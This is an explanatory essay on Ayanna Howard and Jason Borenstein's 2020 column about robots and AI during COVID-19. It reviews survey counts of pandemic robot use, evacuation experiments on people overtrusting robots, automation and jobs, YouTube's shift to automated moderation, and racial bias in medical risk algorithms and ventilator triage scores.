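# Ayanna Howard and Jason Borenstein on AI, Robots and Ethics During COVID-19

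## What the 2020 article argues and recommends

*AI, Robots, and Ethics in the Age of COVID-19* is a column of about 1,100 words by the roboticist Ayanna Howard and the ethicist Jason Borenstein in MIT Sloan Management Review, a magazine for managers. It came out on 12 May 2020, according to Mondaq's *Covid-19 Privacy*, a law firm's commentary on the column. Many people were then under stay-at-home orders, and there was no vaccine. Howard and Borenstein argued that the emergency was quieting justified worries about robots and artificial intelligence (AI), above all about jobs, bias and privacy. They wanted organizations to plan protections before habits formed during the emergency became permanent.

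### The authors

Howard and Borenstein both worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta when they wrote the column. According to its author note, Howard chaired the School of Interactive Computing and directed the Human-Automation Systems Lab, while Borenstein directed the graduate research ethics programs and was associate director of the Center for Ethics and Technology (Howard and Borenstein, 2020). Dalton (2026) reports in *Spelman’s new president has some thoughts on AI* that Howard had earlier worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had founded Zyrobotics, a company that develops assistive technology for children with disabilities.

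Howard and Borenstein had written about robot ethics together for some years. In 2018, they and Alan Wagner wrote about "overtrust" in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. They described it as relying on a machine because one underestimates how likely it is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, or both. Robohub's *HRI 2020 Keynote* (2020), which carries the abstract of a talk mainly about overtrust that Howard gave at a robotics conference in March 2020, lists two more joint papers from 2018. One is on bias and social inequity in robots, and the other is on how parents see healthcare robots for children. Howard and Borenstein had also written an article for American Scientist about both trust and bias. We Count's *Trust and Bias in Robots* summarizes their point that biased AI in healthcare and self-driving cars can lead to bad decisions, and that people's tendency to trust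 AI compounds the problem.

Howard left Georgia Tech for Ohio State University, which named her dean of engineering in November 2020. She has been president of Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, since 1 August 2026. In March 2023, Borenstein began a one-year term running the US National Science Foundation's program on ethical and responsible research, as Georgia Tech announced in *Jason Borenstein, Ph.D., appointed as Program Director for Ethical and Responsible Research* (2023).

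Howard's book *Rebooting the Machines* came out on 10 November 2026. According to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *Rebooting the Machines* (2026), she argues that AI, including robotics, has no built-in moral center, so people have to supply one. The description also presents her as a longtime optimist who now thinks AI is becoming more dystopic. People of Color in Tech's *AI Experts' New Book Explores How Everyone Can Benefit From AI* (2026) adds that she accepts that AI will take away jobs and does not want its future to depend on engineers in Silicon Valley. She made a similar complaint to Dalton about who decides how AI enters a community: "You don't have people asking the right questions in the rooms."

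### Robots in use in 2020

The best count of robots used that spring comes from Robin Murphy, a disaster-response roboticist at Texas A&M University. For *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response*, Murphy, Gandudi and Adams (2020) searched the press, social media and the scientific literature weekly from 27 March to 4 July 2020 and found 203 instances of robots in use because of COVID-19, in 33 countries. The column appeared about halfway through that period. For *An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19*, Murphy, Amin and colleagues (2021) extended the count to a full year, ending on 23 January 2021, and found 338 instances in 48 countries.

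| Category | To July 2020 | To January 2021 | Main uses in the July 2020 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | 74 | 98 | Quarantine enforcement 35, disinfection 25, thermal screening 7 |
| Clinical care | 46 | 85 | Telepresence for health workers 16, disinfection 13, delivering medicines and meals 11 |
| Work and education | 27 | 68 | Sanitation 11, telepresence 7, warehouses 5 |
| Quality of life | 22 | 36 | Delivery 13, social activities 9 |
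| Laboratories and supply chain | 21 | 41 | Delivery 13, moving infectious materials 3 |
| Care outside hospitals | 13 | 10 | Nursing homes and quarantine sites |

(The abstract of the 2020 paper has the 27 and the 22 the other way round. The itemized uses add up to the figures given here.)

Disinfection accounts for 49 of the 203 instances, almost a quarter. Some of those robots shone ultraviolet light in hospital rooms and others sprayed streets from the air. Telepresence robots, remotely driven machines with a screen and camera that let a person be seen and heard somewhere else, account for at least 28, counting hospital reception desks and family visits. Surveillance mostly involved drones. In 33 of the 35 instances of quarantine enforcement, police flew them to look for gatherings, sometimes with a loudspeaker attached. Only seven instances involved screening passers-by for fever with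 thermal sensors, and Murphy and colleagues noted doubts about the accuracy of this screening.

These are counts of reported uses, so they are a poor guide to how many machines were running. The 2020 paper acknowledges that an unusual animal-like robot being tested in a few places may get more press than a disinfection robot used in hundreds of hospitals. Searching in English will also have missed some cases.

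Another survey, which counted only social robots (those built to interact with people), found a similar range of jobs. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer (2022), in *Liaison, safeguard, and well-being*, traced 240 deployments between March and November 2020, 122 of them in hospitals. The robots provided telepresence in 95 deployments and enforced protective measures, such as by checking for masks, in 67. These numbers overlap because most of the robots did several jobs.

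Of the 104 robot models in the 2020 survey, 82 were already on sale or existed as prototypes. This fits the column, where Howard and Borenstein describe an acceleration in the use of robots and make no claim about new inventions. Their phrase "labor-replacing robots" fits the survey less well. People drove the robot remotely in 105 of the 203 instances, and Murphy and colleagues concluded that the robots protected healthcare and public safety workers and did not replace them.

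But that conclusion covers nurses and police officers, while Howard and Borenstein took their examples mainly from shops, recycling centers and customer service. Reported use also grew fastest in workplaces and schools after the column appeared, from 27 instances to 68. Some of that growth may come from reclassification, because Murphy and colleagues regrouped their categories between the two papers. That is probably also why care outside hospitals appears to shrink.

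### From unease to habit

Howard and Borenstein write that most people felt some apprehension about robots and AI before the pandemic. Science fiction may have started it, but some business uses of AI strengthened it by eliminating jobs, reinforcing biases and infringing on privacy. They write that these worries "appear to have been set aside" once the same technologies were helping to slow the virus.

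Their evidence is a run of examples from the first months of 2020:

- robots cleaning floors in grocery stores and sorting at recycling centers
- chatbots taking on more customer service at companies such as PayPal
- automated monitoring of content on platforms such as YouTube
- telepresence robots giving students in Japan an "in-person" graduation
- robots as noisy fans at baseball games in Taiwan, in otherwise empty stadiums
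- early attempts to use AI to monitor infection rates and to help with contact tracing, which means finding the people who were near an infected person so that they can be warned or tested

The floor cleaners, sorters, chatbots and moderation systems on the list do work that people are paid to do. The graduation robots and robot fans filled in for people who could not attend, and nobody lost wages because of them. Both robot surveys count only physical machines, so they exclude chatbots and content moderation systems.

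The examples show that organizations were using more of this technology, but not that the public had stopped worrying about it. A shopper who passes a cleaning robot did not choose it and may dislike it as much as before. Howard and Borenstein cite no poll or study of attitudes, though they do hedge with "appear", and a column written two months into a pandemic could hardly have had good survey data.

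Howard and Borenstein explain the change by saying that people overlook their old unease when a technology's perceived value outweighs its anticipated downsides. This is not in itself a criticism, because someone in May 2020 could have weighed a delivery robot against the risk of infection and been right to choose the robot.

They see a danger in what happens afterwards, and describe several processes that could occur at the same time. Customers who spend months dealing with robots get used to it, and some may want to keep their distance from other people even when they no longer need to. Somebody used to robots delivering food "might not even notice the disappearance of a job" that a person once held. Employers go through something similar when they find that they got by with fewer staff. Howard and Borenstein also predict that people will trust the machines more if the machines help preserve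 their health.

They also suggest that isolation plays a part. As people spend less time with anyone outside their closest circles, their ties to the local community may weaken, and so may their concern about the consequences of robots and AI. They do not explain the connection, but presumably it is easier to ignore the loss of a cashier's job if you no longer know the cashier. The suggestion is the most speculative step in their argument, and they offer nothing to support it.

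Howard and Borenstein predict in the column that trust will rise, but they never use the word "overtrust". Rising trust is only overtrust if people also misjudge the risk, an idea that comes from their other papers. They come closest to it here when they warn that people "may hastily overlook" the bias in AI and the invasiveness of tracking technology. Howard had been speaking about overtrust in healthcare only two months earlier, so she certainly knew the concept. The column also does not discuss disinfection or screening robots, although disinfection was among the most common uses of robots at the time.

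### Jobs, bias and privacy

Howard and Borenstein ask what will happen when people want their old jobs back. Companies that adopted robots during the crisis might conclude that they no longer need a significant percentage of their employees. Howard and Borenstein write that the pandemic had disrupted the jobs of well over 30 million people in the United States, and that some of those jobs are highly susceptible to automation, so the people who held them may not get them back.

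The section on bias is about medicine. Howard and Borenstein write that AI "may be called upon" to help with triage, which means deciding which patients get scarce treatment first, though they name no hospital that was using it this way. In an intensive care unit, triage can determine who gets a ventilator. Algorithms learn from large sets of past medical data. Howard and Borenstein point out that doctors often misdiagnose heart disease in women and frequently undertreat Black patients for pain, and they infer that the data carry the same faults. This would lead to algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors in a system's output that disadvantage one group of people. They say these problems are older than AI, but fear that AI could build them more widely into healthcare if nobody corrects them before the technology spreads.

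Near the end, Howard and Borenstein raise another source of bias. They write that systems adopted during the pandemic will have learned from people's "adaptive behaviors", meaning the way people acted under emergency conditions. The column gives no example, but one could imagine software that learned which patients come to a clinic in April 2020, when many sick people were staying away.

Howard returned to the theme in a December 2020 interview, *Sex, Race, and Robots author Ayanna Howard discusses how to identify, fight bias* (Demaitre, 2020). She said that COVID-19 had sped up the adoption of robots and online assistants, and that "we could get used to certain biases." She thought there was only a short time left to make fundamental changes. The column discusses habit and bias in separate sections, but in the interview she connected them by suggesting that people can get used to a machine's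 bias as well as to the machine.

Howard and Borenstein discuss privacy in the most detail. Companies around the world were proposing phone apps to track contact with infected people, and they mention the one Google and Apple were preparing, which they describe as an opt-in app for people to disclose a diagnosis. They acknowledge that there could be a compelling case for such tracking until the pandemic ends, but they worry about the precedent, since governments and companies may not give up a power once they have it. They expect organizations to be tempted to keep the data for secondary uses, meaning purposes other than the one it was collected for, particularly when those uses are profitable.

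### What they ask of organizations

Howard and Borenstein accept that it may be necessary in the short term to set aside certain norms, regulations and protections, including those on data privacy, to protect people and save lives. But they object to reaching the end of the emergency with no plan for what follows.

What they want done is spread through the column, and some of what looks like advice is phrased only as a question.

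| Subject | What they recommend | What they only ask |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stay alert to bias as adoption and comfort grow; re-examine the AI adopted in the crisis for harmful biases | Nothing |
| Tracking data | Pay special attention to data collection and accuracy; deal with secondary use now, while people are still forgiving | Will plans include sunset clauses? How do you take surveillance powers back? What happens when people want their data returned, or EU rules require its disposal? |
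| Jobs | Develop retraining strategies for people whose work the pandemic disrupted | What happens when people want their former jobs back? |
| Robots and AI in general | Plan ahead and put protections in place | What if tracking comes to seem too invasive but is already an entrenched practice? |

The most concrete measure in the column is the sunset clause, a rule that ends a power or a data collection on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Howard and Borenstein ask whether organizations will build such clauses into their plans. The question makes it fairly clear that they favor doing so, but they do not say what date or condition would be suitable, or who would check that the data had been deleted.

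The recommendations are general. Howard and Borenstein address the organizations that collect and analyze tracking data "and their oversight", but they don't name a regulator or propose a new one. They address their call for retraining to "we", so it is unclear whether employers or governments should pay for it. They also suggest no method for finding bias in a system that is already running. A manager who agreed with all of the recommendations would still have to work out how to carry them out, though an audit procedure would be a lot to expect from a column of this length.

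## How emergency use affects trust in robots and human jobs

Howard and Borenstein's warning about jobs depends on a chain of causes, though their MIT Sloan Management Review column does not present it as one. A robot helps in a crisis, people come to trust it and get used to it, and the employer never refills the job. Any of these steps can fail. People may use a robot in an emergency without trusting it, or trust it and still prefer a human cashier. The robot may also be bad at the job.

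### When trust becomes overtrust

People may be right to trust a machine more. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2018, call this overtrust only when someone underestimates how likely a failure is or how serious it would be. They describe overtrust as a more extreme version of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system when other information contradicts it. *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, 2017) had defined overtrust more in terms of what the machine can do. Under that definition, a person overtrusts a robot by believing that it can do something it cannot, or by taking too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it.

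The 2018 definition can be expressed in numbers as the expected loss from relying on a machine, which is the chance that it fails multiplied by the cost of a failure. In an invented example, a hospital manager is deciding whether a cleaner still needs to wipe each room by hand after a robot disinfects it with ultraviolet light. Wiping costs $30 a room and would catch anything the robot missed. She wrongly believes both that the robot misses a contaminated surface in one room in 1,000 and that a miss costs $5,000 in treatment and lost work.

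| What the manager believes | Chance of a miss | Cost of a miss | Expected loss per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 |
| Right about the cost only | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 |
| Right about the chance only | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $50 |
| The true figures | 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $200 |

She expects to lose $5 a room and save $30, so she stops the wiping. But she underestimates the chance of failure by a factor of ten and its cost by a factor of four, so the true expected loss is $200, 40 times her estimate. Telling her the true failure rate would change her decision, because it would raise her estimate to $50. Telling her only the true cost would not, because $20 is still less than the $30 she saves.

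An emergency can raise the cost of wiping a room by hand. Suppose that during an outbreak each visit also exposes the cleaner to infection, at an expected cost of $250. Wiping a room now costs $280, which is more than the $200 lost through the robot's misses. Using the robot alone is then the right choice, even though the manager reached it with the wrong figures. After the outbreak, wiping costs $30 again, and continuing to use the robot alone loses $170 a room. This is probably the best way to read Howard and Borenstein's worry about trust that people form in a pandemic. The decision may well have been right at the time, but the danger is that nobody reconsiders it afterwards.

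### The evacuation experiments

Howard's own evidence that people overtrust robots in emergencies comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues, including Howard and Wagner, first showed participants how well a robot could guide them, then tested whether they would follow it when an alarm went off. Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the procedure. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the study was about. A hidden researcher drove a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, which led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

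The volunteers then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, they found the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs over it.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 who had watched it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues had expected those 13 to ignore it, so they tried worse failures on small groups. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list a "broken" robot, an immobilized robot (five people) and a robot that gave incorrect guidance (six people). The robot that gave incorrect guidance pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of the six people, possibly only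 four, still did not leave the way they had come in.

In 2018, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard gave the figure as 95%, which is probably consistent with the 100%. The 100% covers the 26 people in the main experiment, all of whom followed the robot. The 95% appears to include the follow-up conditions, and it also counts people who stood beside the robot without going where it pointed. It would fit a count of 40 of the 42 volunteers.

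The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it seems. The smoke was in the hallway people had entered through, and the robot was pointing them to another exit, so following it was not obviously a mistake. The dark room is a much clearer case, but it involved only six people. According to Wagner's slides, participants also rated the emergency low for realism. Someone who suspects that a fire is staged risks nothing by following a robot, and so has not misjudged any risk. Since most of the volunteers were students, we also can't infer much from the experiment about how older people or trained staff would behave.

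People's later explanations are also hard to interpret. Most said they followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would have programmed it to lead them astray. But Borenstein and colleagues reported in 2017 that many also reasoned that since they had followed the robot, they must have trusted it. That sounds like an explanation they worked out afterwards. According to Wagner's slides, participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign, so attention may explain some of the effect.

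People were much less forgiving of robots' mistakes on a computer screen. In the team's earlier virtual evacuations, most of those who saw the robot make a mistake did not follow it later. Robinette also reported a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a guidance task. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested this online with 480 people, who had 40 seconds to get out of a simulated office. In some versions one robot led the way, and in others a chain of stationary robots directed people from one to the next. Some participants had already seen the robot take a pointless figure-eight route, and some saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

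| Share who followed the robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| One robot leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point the way, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point the way, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

At least in a simulation, whether people follow a robot depends on how it has behaved and, to a large extent, on what other people do. When a crowd ran the other way, 45% of people followed the robot leading them if it had not made an earlier mistake, compared with 12% if it had.

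The first result has held up better with physical robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people, and 95.28% of participants followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. (The match with the 95% from 2018 is a coincidence.) But in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) mentions another team whose robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees, and warns that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over to a real emergency.

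People in a fire have only seconds to decide, but grocery shoppers in May 2020 had months to get used to a floor-cleaning robot. Older research on complacency is more relevant to this slower change. Borenstein and colleagues cite work showing that people tend to become complacent as automation increases and may then stop monitoring the system properly. They also point to drivers who followed satellite navigation into lakes.

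Even without an emergency, some people take surprising risks with robots. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked to be let into a locked dormitory. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. Fifteen people suspected it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Those 13 had considered the danger, so if they overtrusted the robot, they did so by underestimating the chance that it carried a bomb.

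### The case that people trust machines too little

The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Robophobia* that trusting machines too little is the more serious mistake. He thinks people should judge a machine by whether it does better than the current method, but that they instead demand near perfection. Much of his evidence comes from medicine. Several studies found that patients preferred a human provider even when told that the human was less effective, and in a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 36% would have agreed to robot-assisted surgery. Doctors also tend to prefer their own intuition to statistical models that outperform them.

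If Woods is right, the column's advice has a drawback that Howard and Borenstein don't discuss. A hospital that delays using a good disinfection robot because its staff feel uneasy may end up with more infections.

One of Woods's weaker examples compares Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous system on to one crash per 492,000 miles for US drivers in general. Drivers probably use such a system mostly on easy roads, so the sevenfold difference overstates how much safer it is. Woods does accept that people sometimes rely too much on machines, including ones they distrusted at first.

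Both sides can be right because they mostly measure different things. Woods relies heavily on what people say they would choose, usually before they have used the machine, while the evacuation studies record what people did when a robot was in front of them. For example, someone might refuse a robot surgeon in a survey but still follow a robot down a corridor in an evacuation.

More recent research also found a gap between liking a machine and obeying it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, apparently from 2025, describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they switched to its answer. The pattern held for moral judgments, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, where people liked the humanlike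 voice better but listened more to the robotic one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, meaning that people see machines as more objective than humans. In a self-driving car simulation, though, participants did not consistently obey either the humanlike or the robotic AI.

This complicates the 2018 advice from Wagner, Borenstein and Howard to avoid features that encourage people to treat robots as human. They expected such features to create false familiarity. In Scott-Sharoni's experiments, people obeyed a plainly robotic system more, so removing humanlike features might increase deference in some settings. The finding also means that attitude surveys are an uncertain guide to how people will behave.

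### Whether the pandemic made robots more acceptable

Howard and Borenstein first predicted that acceptance of robots would rise, and surveys can at least show whether it did. The closest to a proper test is a survey in which researchers asked the same 830 Finnish workers the same questions four times between autumn 2019 and spring 2021. On a seven-point scale, comfort with using a robot as a tool at work was 0.33 points higher during the pandemic than before it, and comfort with having a robot as a colleague was 0.29 points higher. These changes are small, and some of the rise may have happened without the pandemic, since it reached everyone and left no comparison group.

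The Finnish results also support the idea that people get used to robots. Workers who had their first contact with a robot during the survey became more comfortable with robots as tools, but their feelings about robot colleagues showed no clear effect. The difference between people with and without experience was about four times as large as the change within individuals. Much of the usual link between experience and comfort may therefore come from the kind of people who end up working with robots.

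Fear of infection seems to matter more than the date. For *Contagious humans* (2024), Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 1,273 people online in June 2020 to imagine living in a nursing home. Half read about a human caregiver and half about a robot, in one scene involving personal hygiene and another involving a glass of water. On a scale from 0 to 6, average comfort was 4.40 with the human and 3.71 with the robot. But the gap depended on how much people worried about catching a virus from human caregivers. For the hygiene scene, the study's regression implies a gap of about two points among people with no such worry and almost none among the most worried.

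That fits Howard and Borenstein's suggestion that people overlook their unease when a technology seems valuable enough. It does not show that the pandemic changed anyone's mind, since Schönmann and colleagues asked each person only once and had no figures from before COVID-19. If fear caused the higher comfort, some of that comfort would probably fade with the fear.

Zhong, Coca-Stefaniak and colleagues (2022), in *Technology acceptance before and after COVID-19*, compared 247 responses from Chinese hotel guests before the outbreak with 601 afterwards and found that acceptance of hotel robots had risen. Guests also cared more about usefulness and less about ease of use than before. The researchers leave open whether the change was a temporary, practical response to the virus.

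Together, the three studies make it fairly likely that acceptance rose, at least for a while. None measured overtrust, because none compared people's beliefs about a robot's failures with how often it failed.

Public worry about AI did not go away for good, and by 2026 many Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Someone could think this and still be happy with a delivery robot, but such widespread concern is evidence against any strong claim that emergency use would leave people unconcerned.

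### Robots that nobody had fully tested

The disinfection robot in the invented example has real counterparts. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (Barfoot, Burgner-Kahrs and colleagues, 2020), a white paper from the University of Toronto Robotics Institute, reported that hospitals were using disinfection robots extensively although nobody yet knew how well they worked on soft surfaces such as bedding, seating and protective equipment. Barfoot and colleagues wanted more testing before broad deployment, with pilot studies to settle doses and methods. They otherwise argued for more investment in robots, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

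It is harder to judge how far to trust an ultraviolet disinfection robot than the evacuation robot, whose mistakes people could see. A surface looks the same whether or not the light has disinfected it. A hospital could use such a robot for months without learning its failure rate, and staff might take the lack of visible problems as a sign that it works.

On the other hand, Barfoot and colleagues found that the robots spreading fastest were those already in wide use before the pandemic, followed by existing machines that companies could easily adapt. Similarly, most models in the survey by Murphy and colleagues were already on sale or existed as prototypes. New robots for tasks such as taking swabs were unlikely to be ready in time. Familiar equipment is generally safer to rely on in a crisis because people already know how it fails, but that knowledge is less useful when the equipment is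 given a new job. For example, a warehouse robot may have driven reliably for years, but that is no evidence that a newly attached disinfecting lamp will work safely in a hospital.

### Whether employers still needed people

Like Howard and Borenstein, others expected the pandemic to speed up automation. ACM SIGAI's *COVID AI* quotes a New York Times article suggesting that social distancing rules could push more industries to automate faster. In *Working With Robots in a Post-Pandemic World*, Beane and Brynjolfsson wrote that robots attracted interest because they could do repetitive physical work when many workers could not safely enter the building. The cost was also falling. Under "robots as a service", a company could pay each time a robot handled an item instead of spending its cash reserves on machines.

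How a company pays for a robot can affect whether it keeps using it after an emergency. A company that has bought a robot has a reason to keep using it, because the money is already spent. A company that pays by the item can stop more easily, though it may also find it easier to start.

There were also reasons to expect less automation. Companies were short of money, and Barfoot and colleagues questioned how many potential new customers would survive and have the capital to invest. Existing customers were using more automation partly to cope with a shortage of workers, and a robot that covers for someone off sick does not necessarily take that person's job. Even so, Barfoot and colleagues expected much of the growth in robot use to last, because of gains in safety, efficiency and convenience.

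Wages could recover even if robots stay in use. The economist Edmund Phelps describes one way this could happen in *The Robot Question*, an August 2020 commentary for Project Syndicate. Robots that do human work push wages down at first, but they also raise the rate of profit, which encourages investment, and the investment brings wages back up. Phelps is writing about wages in general, whereas Howard and Borenstein ask about people who want their old jobs back. A former cashier might still have to find other work even if wages recovered completely, so his argument does not remove the need for the retraining they recommend.

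These were all forecasts, and the large job losses of spring 2020 could not confirm them. A shop might have cut staff that year because it had installed robots, because customers were staying at home, or because they had started buying online. To isolate the effect of robots, researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without them, and keep counting staff after customers returned.

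One example from the column got an early test in March 2020, when YouTube sent many of its moderators home and relied more on automated systems to find videos that broke its rules. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, up from 6.1 million in the first (Tubefilter, 2020). By September it was bringing back more human moderators.

The reason was the quality of the machines' work. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people. According to YouGov, he said computers lack the human ability to understand cultural context and nuance. Users appealed against about 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed half of them, while Search Engine Journal puts the usual share at a quarter. The Financial Times, in an extract in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020), wrote that a significant proportion of the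 removed videos had broken no rules. YouTube restored about 160,000 videos on appeal, or about 1.4% of those removed, but most people whose videos were removed never appealed, so the number of mistakes could be much higher.

YouTube's emergency arrangement did not become fully permanent, and human judgment turned out to be worth paying for. YouTube knew from the start that the machines would be less accurate and accepted more wrongful removals for a time, so this was not a case of overtrust. Conditions were unusually good for a reversal because the people affected by mistakes noticed them and could appeal, and YouTube could count how often appeals succeeded. Few of the column's other examples have similar checks. If a grocery store's cleaning robot does a slightly worse job than the person it replaced, customers cannot appeal, and the manager may notice only the lower wage bill.

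## Bias in medical data and triage systems

In their MIT Sloan Management Review column, Howard and Borenstein based their fear of biased triage on doctors' errors involving women's heart disease and Black patients' pain. Such errors make a triage system biased only if they enter its data. A patient who misses out on a ventilator because of a wrong prediction cannot appeal, as YouTube's users could when software removed a video by mistake.

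### How doctors' errors get into a model

A model that predicts heart disease learns from doctors' recorded diagnoses, which may be wrong. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women come to a hospital with the same chest pain, and 100 people in each group have heart disease. Doctors find it in 90 of the men but only 60 of the women. A model trained on these records learns that the risk is 9% for men and 6% for women, although the true risk is 10% for both. If the hospital orders further tests for anyone above 8%, only the men get them. Checking the model against the records would not reveal the problem, because the records contain the same mistakes.

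Pain is even harder to measure, since a record may show which drugs a doctor prescribed but not how much the patient hurt. Doctors tend to prescribe less pain medication to Black patients, so developers who used prescriptions as a proxy for pain would train the model to underestimate how much those patients hurt.

Even accurate measurements can mislead. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* that creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to judge kidney function, is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well.

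A model's decisions then shape the data for the next model. In the invented hospital, the women who get no further tests also get fewer diagnoses, so a model trained a year later would put their risk below 6%. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *High Tech, High Risk*, compare such models to self-fulfilling prophecies and give policing as an example: police patrol a "high-risk" neighborhood more heavily and so make more arrests there for petty crimes. A patient who gets no ventilator because a model predicted death will probably die, which will make the prediction look correct.

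Howard and Borenstein had considered triage before the pandemic, in *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations*, which appeared online in 2017 and in a journal issue in 2018. They asked whether a medical robot should help a child before an older adult, and reasoned that because people cannot fully remove bias from such decisions, the robots they program will have it too. They were mostly writing about future machines but proposed two checks that are more specific than anything in the column. One is to change only a person's race in the input and see whether the decision changes. The other is to compare a medical robot's decisions and quality of care across races or genders.

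### Spending as a stand-in for need

A well-documented case of a biased proxy was already public when the column appeared, though Howard and Borenstein do not mention it there. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

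The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

Obermeyer and colleagues' test of bias was whether a score meant the same thing for both groups. If R is the risk score and Y is the outcome that matters, the score is unbiased when

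E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. The algorithm did not meet this standard when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of care, and unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

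| Average per patient per year | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost divided by illnesses | About $6,280 | About $4,440 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the published averages, and it ignores how serious each illness was. Black patients in this sample cost more on average because they were sicker, but they cost less for a given amount of illness. So the algorithm could predict costs well for both groups and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* makes the common simplification that Black patients typically cost less.

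Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that they later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. It also cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical center. The findings are therefore historical and do not measure bias in the software hospitals use now.

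Developers can also look for this kind of error before they build anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for finding which label would produce the least bias. With a sample of only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, the method could identify the best choice among total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

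### The severity scores in ventilator plans

US hospitals' plans for rationing ventilators in 2020 mostly relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which is much simpler than AI. It gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six signs of organ trouble, including low blood pressure and high creatinine, for a total of up to 24. A doctor can calculate the score by hand from fixed rules, whereas a machine-learned tool derives its own weights from past records. Most plans put patients with lower scores first because they seemed more likely to survive. Pennsylvania's plan gave top priority to scores below 6, New York's to scores below 8 and Maryland's to scores below 9.

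Many hospitals never used their crisis plans. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 Midwestern hospitals from March 2020 to March 2022 and found that none activated its plan or ran out of ventilators. AI also played little part. Jess Whittlestone, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, said in a June 2020 interview that only a handful of projects were testing it for diagnosis or for allocating resources across hospitals. *What opportunities have we missed by not having these procedures in place?* (2020) contains an extract from the interview.

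The plans were still biased when Miller and colleagues applied them to records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In the top-priority group under Pennsylvania's plan, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. To even out the death rates, they had to loosen the cutoff for Black patients by two points. On that basis, Black patients would have been wrongly excluded during a severe shortage in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients.

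The score did overestimate Black patients' risk, but that figure probably overstates the harm. The 2,601 stays are all those of Black patients with a score of 6 or 7, and the published counts imply that 9.4% of them ended in death, compared with 11.1% for White patients with the same scores, who would also have missed out.

SOFA does not use race, so it would pass Howard and Borenstein's test of changing only the race input. Comparing decisions by race would not have revealed much either, because the median score was 4 in both groups. Miller and colleagues found the problem only when they compared deaths among patients with similar scores. They think another study found no disparity because it looked only at how many patients of each race fell into each priority group.

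None of these patients had COVID-19. Among 2,320 people admitted with the disease to Yale New Haven Health's hospitals in 2020, Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or higher, according to *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found that Black patients in another large health system also had higher scores, but found no significant difference in deaths. This pattern would be expected if the score overstates Black patients' risk, though the study may have missed a small difference in deaths.

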